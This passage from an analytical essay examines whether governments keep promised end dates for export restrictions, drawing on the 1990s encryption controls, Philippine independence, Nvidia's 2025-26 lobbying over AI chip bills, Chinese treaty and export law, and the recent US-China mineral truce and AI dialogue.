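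For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin asked about a dozen participants in the dispute why the government abandoned key escrow. They conclude that the industry's warning about lost foreign markets decided the matter. Microsoft did much of its lobbying through trade associations. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, raised the subject with President Clinton at a fundraising event in 1997. By his account, Clinton said Bidzos had the better argument, but the heads of the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI were all urging caution. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, said nobody had examined the industry's claim closely. He also thought privacy groups would have been far weaker without the companies.

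The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and they had reputations to defend. The interviews also cover key escrow, which the government gave up before it lifted the export controls, though both disputes involved the same companies and arguments.

Individuals, not companies, brought the most important court cases. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program online. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. After Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, she struck those down too, but the government won a delay while it appealed. A judge in Washington had dismissed a similar suit by the engineer Phil Karn.

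In May 1999 an appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. That September the White House announced that it would remove virtually all restrictions on exports of retail encryption, and new rules followed in January 2000. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees disagreed about whether the earlier rulings had mattered. A former NSA official said they were the main reason key escrow ended, while Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's committee on encryption, said the policy papers sent to the president never presented the rulings as relevant.

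Congress was also a threat. In the late 1990s, a bill to lift restrictions on encryption won what Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) calls an impressive show of support, although it never became law.

Chip makers have a harder case to make. Nvidia's best customers abroad can't easily buy an equivalent chip elsewhere, so B stays high, and some American companies benefit from the controls. Controls on model weights are more like the encryption rules. Weights are files that anyone can copy, and a developer who wanted to publish them could try Bernstein's argument, though judges might not agree that billions of learned numbers are speech in the way a human-written program is.

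### Farmers and the independence of the Philippines

The Philippine Independence Act of March 1934 promised to end American rule after a ten-year transition. American farmers were among its strongest supporters. Philippine sugar and coconut oil entered the United States duty-free, and during the Depression sugar growers and dairy farmers wanted tariffs on them. Coconut oil was used in margarine, which competed with butter. Independence would make the Philippines a foreign country, so its goods would be subject to tariffs. Labour unions backed the act because it would immediately cut Filipino immigration to 50 people a year.

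These groups met Dai's conditions. They expected to gain when the United States kept its promise, they had votes in many states, and they would easily notice if it missed a fixed date. Their support had already helped Congress pass a similar act over President Hoover's veto in January 1933. The Philippine legislature rejected that version, which let the United States keep military bases. The 1934 act dropped the army bases and left naval bases for later negotiation, and the legislature accepted it unanimously.

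The transition began in November 1935, and the act set independence for the first 4 July after the transition ended. Japan occupied the islands for much of the Second World War, which would have given Washington an excuse to delay. The United States still recognised Philippine independence on 4 July 1946, only ten months after Japan surrendered.

Farmers deserve less credit for the American withdrawal in 1946 than for the act itself. In May 1934, weeks after the act passed, Congress capped imports of Philippine sugar and taxed coconut oil, so farmers got much of their protection without waiting for independence. By 1946 the government had other reasons to leave. Filipinos had fought beside American troops, President Roosevelt had repeated the promise during the war, and keeping a colony would have embarrassed the United States while it was urging other countries to give up theirs.

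The tariffs that farmers had wanted did not start on time either. The Philippine Trade Act of 1946 kept trade free of duty for eight more years, within quotas, and then phased tariffs in until 1974. In return, the Philippines had to give Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit its natural resources. It had little choice, because Congress had made war-damage payments above $500 depend on its agreement. In 1947 the United States also obtained military bases for 99 years. Independence came on the fixed date, but followers of a leading AI power should expect other interests to add conditions when a sunset arrives, particularly if the followers need something else from the leader by then.

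### Nvidia's lobbying and its opponents

Nvidia has more money at stake in chip exports than any other American company. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks championed the GAIN AI Act, which had bipartisan support and would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before sellers could send them to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the bill with the White House's backing, and that negotiators removed it from the defence bill that December. Because the White House and Nvidia wanted the same thing, it is unclear whether Nvidia would have won alone.

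Banks later claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China and its region in the three months to October 2026, so if he is right, the campaign cost less than five hours of those sales.

A year after Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act, Congress was close to passing tighter limits. Nvidia's influence had begun to decline before any scandal, since the House committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026. Representative Darrell Issa, the only member who voted present, asked for changes to keep congressional reviews from delaying chip production, according to Roll Call. Another Republican, Bill Huizenga, alleged that some of the bill's online critics were paid to oppose it.

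Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his ties to the former Megaspeed executive. Reuters reports that American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. When Congress took up the matter, investigators had not established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that any company secrets had leaked, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

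Without waiting for the investigation, Senator Schumer called for quick passage of three bills, including the AI Overwatch Act. Banks and Warren alleged that Nvidia had won approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, some to companies with reported military ties. By early December, all three bills were set to go into the defence bill.

Huang had returned as chief executive after 11 days, with Trump's help, but their friendship did not restore Nvidia's position. At a Senate hearing that December, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, and Banks pointed out that this was the aim of the bill Nvidia had helped defeat.

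Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment did slightly better. The Match Act, one of the three bills, would restrict the machines that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China, which provides about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies would need permission instead. A company can win a technical concession even when politicians are hostile to its main demand.

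### Sales are not the same as a sunset

Even a powerful company may settle for less than the follower was promised. In 1996 Apple, IBM and RSA joined an alliance of eleven companies, later more than fifty, to develop encryption that would satisfy Gore's conditions. They were willing to sell foreigners products whose keys a third party could hand to police. Nvidia and other companies in its industry had said that tracking chips after export might not be feasible. But in December 2026, with Congress about to require it, Nvidia similarly gave way and announced that many foreign data-centre customers would have to install software that reports where their chips are.

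A chip maker might also be content with licences to sell to its largest customers. It would then have little reason to demand that the control end, and might even prefer a licensing system that keeps competitors out. Small followers have the most to fear from this. Nvidia, for example, would lose very little revenue from a broken promise to Brazil if it could sell freely to a few rich buyers.

A chip shortage weakens the pressure further. Suppose a chip costs 10 to make, and a foreign buyer would pay 40 for it and an American buyer 38. If the factory has spare capacity, an export control costs the maker 30 per chip, because it loses the sale. If the factory is already selling everything it can make, the control costs only 2 per chip, because an American buys the chip instead. American buyers would lobby to keep the control, so m could be negative even though the chip maker opposed it. Supporters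 of the GAIN AI Act wanted to give American buyers this kind of priority.

In the earlier invented example, the government kept a four-year promise because it would have lost 62 and gained 54 from a disguised breach. If m fell from 20 to below 12, the government would break that promise. If m fell to minus 10, it would lose only 32 from the breach. For the 12-year promise, m would have to be about 68 to prevent a disguised breach, more than three times its original value.

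Company pressure to end restrictions is strongest when sellers have chips that nobody at home wants, when foreigners can buy from someone else, and when many industries share the loss. The software industry met the last two conditions. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and unsold stock gave it a strong motive to fight, but a company has less to fight for once it takes the loss and finds other customers. By December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

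Followers can try to keep companies interested in the sunset by placing orders, with deposits, for delivery the day after it, so that a delay would cost the seller revenue it expected. They could also buy from several chip makers and cloud companies, because a promise that depends on one company's lobbying can fail if its chief executive is disgraced. Neither precaution would help much if AI developers in the sellers' own country were waiting to buy the same chips.

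## Pledges, treaties and audiences in China

China could be on either side of an AI bargain. It wants American chip controls to end, but it also controls minerals that chipmakers need and might one day ask others to accept restrictions of its own. If Beijing promised a sunset, the pressures described so far would do little to help followers enforce it. China has no opposition party or independent courts, and its companies rarely lobby against the government in public. The Communist Party's own leaders might punish a broken promise if they could act together.

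### Making and leaving a treaty

Under China's constitution, the State Council, or cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president acts on its decision. The Standing Committee has about 175 members and does most of the legislature's work between annual sessions. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires its vote for political treaties, border treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties have agreed that it needs ratification. The State Council can approve most others itself. Followers who wanted a vote on a sunset could therefore get one by writing a ratification clause into the treaty.

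They would learn little from the vote, because the Standing Committee hardly ever refuses what the party leadership wants. One exception came in April 1999, when it fell one vote short of passing a change to the highway law, but it passed the change that October. Ratification would take a Chinese leader almost no effort, whereas in the earlier example getting a treaty through the Senate took effort worth 20, which helped to keep insincere governments out. But a failure to ratify is more revealing in China than in the United States. An American president who means to keep a promise may lack the 67 votes, while China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it signed in 1998, because its leaders prefer not to.

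On paper, a Chinese leader has less freedom to leave a treaty than an American president. China's 1990 treaty law requires the same procedure for leaving as for joining, so the Standing Committee would have to vote again. The committee meets about every two months, and a leader who wanted to withdraw could expect it to agree. But the vote would be public, so a government that wanted to hide a breach would not withdraw and would look for another way around the treaty.

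The Chinese constitution doesn't rank treaties against statutes. Some laws, such as the one on civil procedure, let a treaty prevail where the two differ, but these laws mostly concern private disputes. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges hearing cases about trade regulation to apply Chinese law rather than apply the World Trade Organization's agreements directly. If a Chinese rule has two reasonable readings, judges should choose the one that fits China's treaties, much as American judges do under *Charming Betsy*. That wouldn't help an exporter if officials had refused it a licence under a clear rule.

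The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 gives the government a broader excuse to keep a restriction past its sunset. It commits the state to carrying out treaties in good faith, but forbids doing so in a way that harms sovereignty, national security or the public interest. The government could cite this prohibition without leaving the treaty, though other countries could still treat the extension as a breach of international law.

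### What officials can do without a treaty vote

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gives the executive about as much discretion as the American act of 2018. The Ministry of Commerce handles most civilian goods with military uses. With the State Council's approval, officials can ban exports of a listed item to a particular country or put temporary controls on an unlisted one. A temporary control can last at most two years. Before it expires, officials must review it and then cancel it, extend it or add the item to the permanent list. The law therefore requires a decision within two years but leaves it to the officials who imposed the control.

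The law requires officials to consider China's international obligations and commitments to other countries when they decide on a licence. A promised sunset would count as such a commitment. But officials must also weigh national security and the sensitivity of the item, and the law doesn't rank these factors. A company refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but it can't go to court because the review's result is final. Another article lets China retaliate against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm it. Since Beijing regards American chip controls as abuse, it could describe almost any extension of its own controls as retaliation.

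For a sunset that Beijing promised in an announcement, l would therefore be about as low as for one in a BIS rule. The rest of the cost would have to come from an audience or from abroad.

### An audience inside the party

Fearon expected autocrats to have trouble tying their hands, since nobody can vote them out. In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that many of them answer to people who can remove them. In her account, audience costs require three conditions in any political system. Some domestic group must be able and willing to act together against the leader, it must think that abandoning a public commitment is worse than never making one, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

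Weeks compares the first condition to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them take part. Suppose a senior official would gain 10 if colleagues joined him in removing the leader and would lose 40 if they did not. He should act only if he thinks the chance of success is above 80 per cent. If the leader controls the secret police and can imprison plotters, the loss might be 190, and the chance would have to exceed 95 per cent. Officials who owe their posts to the leader have another reason to hold back, because they may lose those posts if he is removed.

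By this account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev faced a domestic audience. The secret police did not answer to him alone, and the colleagues who removed him in 1964 secured its cooperation first. Nearly all top officials kept their jobs afterwards. Foreigners could also see that he was at risk, since Western newspapers had reported on his troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis.

Weeks tested the argument on records of military disputes. Democracies were no better at signalling their resolve than most kinds of autocracy, though they were better at it than regimes in which one man controlled appointments and the security services, some monarchies, new democracies and unstable dictatorships. Like most of this research, her test concerns threats, so it is stronger evidence that an autocrat can commit himself to a fight than that he can commit himself to a concession.

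Under a collective leadership, China would have been among the autocracies with a domestic audience able to punish its leader. It now looks more like one of the exceptions. In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. In October 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader and filled the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee with men close to him. In 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and eight other senior officers. Xi's colleagues may still be numerous and powerful, but each would prefer that someone else take the risk of opposing him. Even if they could act together, foreign governments would have trouble seeing it.

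Xi's hold on power has one advantage for followers. An American president who promises a 12-year sunset will have left office when it falls due, whereas Xi has no fixed date for leaving. But he is 73 and would be 85 by then. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told him that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. That assurance depended on both men staying in power, and Trump had two years left in office.

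The earlier 12-year example can show how angry Xi's colleagues would have to be. The figures are again invented. The restriction starts at a value of 40 and gains 8 per cent a year. Suppose the legal burden is 10, companies exert no pressure and the foreign response does 20 worth of damage. Party insiders follow policy closely, so v stays at 0.9.

| Sunset due after | Gain from keeping the restriction | Punishment needed to make the government keep its promise |
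|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 54 | 27 |
| 8 years | 74 | 49 |
| 12 years | 101 | 79 |

If the party's leaders would impose the same punishment of 60 as the voters in the American example, the government would keep an eight-year promise but not a 12-year one. If they approved of the extension, the government would break even the four-year promise. Insiders who worry about China's rivalry with the United States would probably approve, unless they feared the foreign response to the breach.

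### What Chinese citizens tell survey researchers

Ordinary citizens are a second possible audience. Americans surveyed by Takei, Moon and Imada expected people in a dictatorship to disapprove of an empty threat about as much as voters in a democracy would. Experiments in China suggest they were right about the disapproval.

In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, published in 2021, Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen found that respondents disapproved substantially more of their government when it failed to carry out a threat or a commitment. Concern about their country's international reputation partly explained the disapproval, as it had in the American experiment by Levy and colleagues. This is the most encouraging of the Chinese results for sunsets because it covers commitments as well as threats.

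Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other reminded respondents of real events. Respondents disapproved more when the government did nothing after an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not act on, so a leader could gain from tough talk alone. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success, or reminded people of the injustices foreign powers had done to China.

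In 2018 Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston studied how China's leaders could back down in a crisis with Japan over disputed islands without angering the public. Their survey experiment randomly varied the government's justification. Disapproval fell when leaders appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cited the cost of war to economic development, or turned to economic sanctions or United Nations mediation instead of force. A similar excuse did not reduce disapproval of the American president in Trager and Vavreck's study. If the Chinese result holds outside surveys, a Chinese leader can retreat with less public disapproval than the basic penalty for backing down suggests.

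Respondents in China may also hide what they think. In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg compared direct questions about support for the regime with a method that conceals each person's answer, and estimated that direct questions inflated support by about 25 percentage points. The experiments understate the penalty if people hide more of their criticism when the government has behaved badly, but not if they hide it equally whatever story they read.

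The larger problem is that these experiments mostly concern territorial disputes, where nationalism pushes a government towards firmness. Keeping a promise to sell gallium to American chipmakers, or to stop requiring foreign companies to get a Chinese licence, would mean making a concession. Citizens who dislike empty threats against Japan may be pleased when Beijing keeps its leverage over Washington. Li and Chen's result suggests that some of them would still mind the damage to China's credibility, but nobody seems to have asked them about a broken promise to lift an export control.

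The government also controls how much of an audience it has. Weiss's work on Chinese nationalism contrasts two crises with the United States. The authorities allowed protests after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which made a soft response riskier for them. They prevented protests after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. Leaders can therefore allow protests when they want to look unable to back down. It is hard to imagine protesters demanding that the government remove an export licence on time, and censors could keep most citizens from learning that it had missed the deadline.

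### The no-first-use pledge

Beijing's best-known lasting promise dates from 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, when it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in any circumstances. It has repeated the pledge ever since, and in July 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers sign a treaty making the same commitment. A 2013 defence white paper left the pledge out, which made foreign analysts wonder whether the policy had changed. The next white paper, in 2015, restated it.

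China has kept its no-first-use pledge for more than 60 years, across wars and border clashes with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. But for most of that time it had little to gain from breaking it. In 1964 the United States had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, while China had just tested its first device. Using a nuclear weapon first would have invited destruction. In the inequality, B was tiny and r was enormous, so the pledge held without audience costs.

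China may have more to gain from breaking the pledge as its arsenal grows. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. No domestic law or treaty vote backs the pledge, so if it survives, the reason will again be fear of retaliation. The pledge also requires less than a sunset does, because China only has to keep refraining from an action, while a government that promises a sunset has to give up a restriction it still has.

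### Xi's promises in Washington

Xi said beside President Obama at the White House on 25 September 2015 that China did not intend to pursue militarisation in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it had been building artificial islands. By the end of 2016, satellite pictures showed anti-aircraft guns on the artificial islands, and in 2018 American media reported that China had installed missiles there. In 2022 the American commander in the region said that China had fully militarised at least three of the islands.

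Beijing said it had built only what it needed to protect its territory, and accused the United States of militarising the sea with its warships. Xi had stated an intention without defining "militarisation", so Chinese officials could define the term to exclude what China had built and insist that he had kept his word. There was no sign that anyone in China held the broken pledge against him, and Chinese citizens who cared about the islands had more reason to applaud.

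During the same visit, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their own companies. This promise did better at first. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and soon after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking. It was steepest in the summer before Xi's visit, when Washington was preparing sanctions. Beijing was also reorganising its armed forces, which may have reduced freelance hacking.

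In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior official at America's National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers. Beijing denied the accusations. The timing suggests that the threat of American sanctions did more to restrain China than the pledge did, and that the threat restrained China less once America had imposed tariffs anyway. Hacking is also hard to trace, so even an audience that wanted to punish the government for breaking this promise would rarely know for certain that it had.

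### The suspended mineral controls

The trade truce gives more recent evidence. In October 2025 China announced its broadest controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. After the Busan summit, it suspended them for a year, and it kept that promise for the full year. According to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, Beijing announced the two-month extension only a day before the suspension was due to lapse, in a short statement that gave no other details.

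The suspension was narrower than the word "truce" might suggest. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the small news outlet Global Rift, reports that an earlier set of licences stayed in force throughout. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes a similar pattern for other minerals.

| Chinese restriction | Position at the start of December 2026 |
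|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets (April 2025) | In force, never suspended |
| Controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and some battery materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
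| General licence requirement for those minerals | In force |
| Ban on sales to American military users | In force |

Even if a follower secured a sunset for one of these rules, its buyers could still be waiting for a licence under another. According to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026), the White House announced in 2025 that Beijing would also issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would spare American buyers from applying for each shipment. Outsiders can't easily check how freely officials grant licences, so a government could slow approvals without announcing it. Followers should ask for a quantity delivered by a set date as well as the end of a named rule.

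Foreign pressure explains the extensions better than domestic opinion does. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needed to stop export controls from escalating, and that bringing back its own controls on rare earths would wreck the truce. She thought Trump was Xi's best hope against the officials behind the American measures. The day after Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium ban, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. A suspension of only two months lets Beijing reconsider after each such move.

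### What China has promised on AI

China has made its AI promises mostly to developing countries. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies or unilateral coercion. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. That September China promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

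None of these is a sunset. Other governments can check the promise of ten training programmes because it has a number and a date, but it costs little and takes nothing from China's position. The 2023 initiative could matter more. Gallium and germanium are part of the chip supply chain, so a developing country cut off by Chinese mineral controls could quote Xi's words against him. That would embarrass Beijing in the countries whose support it seeks, and so add something to r. In Takei's experiment, China lost much of the little credibility it had among Americans when it broke a commitment to a "peaceful rise", and it has more credibility to lose in Africa or South East Asia.

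Chinese companies have also published the weights of many strong models. A government can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so access to these models doesn't depend on a promise. Beijing could still stop companies from publishing new ones.

The dialogue with Washington is more modest. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), citing the Chinese commerce ministry, reported that the first session took place in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led it. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, Bessent said that besides setting up the channel for reporting incidents, the two sides wanted to agree on the main risks, including rogue AI agents and hackers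 outside government control. They planned to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

Chinese officials have been careful to limit the role of their dialogue with the United States. Asked whether it was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This matters to countries behind the leading AI powers, because many more governments could complain if China broke a promise made at the UN than if it broke one made only to Washington.

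It is unclear whether the second session took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in November that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

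Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but the two governments' accounts differ. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent, giving the American account, first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" involving AI and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

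Followers who want a Chinese promise to have an audience should therefore insist that Beijing publish the same text in Chinese on the same day. They might also choose a restriction that influential people in China want to end. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. If China accepted a common cap on AI training, scientists and companies who shared his view would press for it to end on time. They would have no such reason to oppose a Chinese control on minerals, which does not hold back their work.
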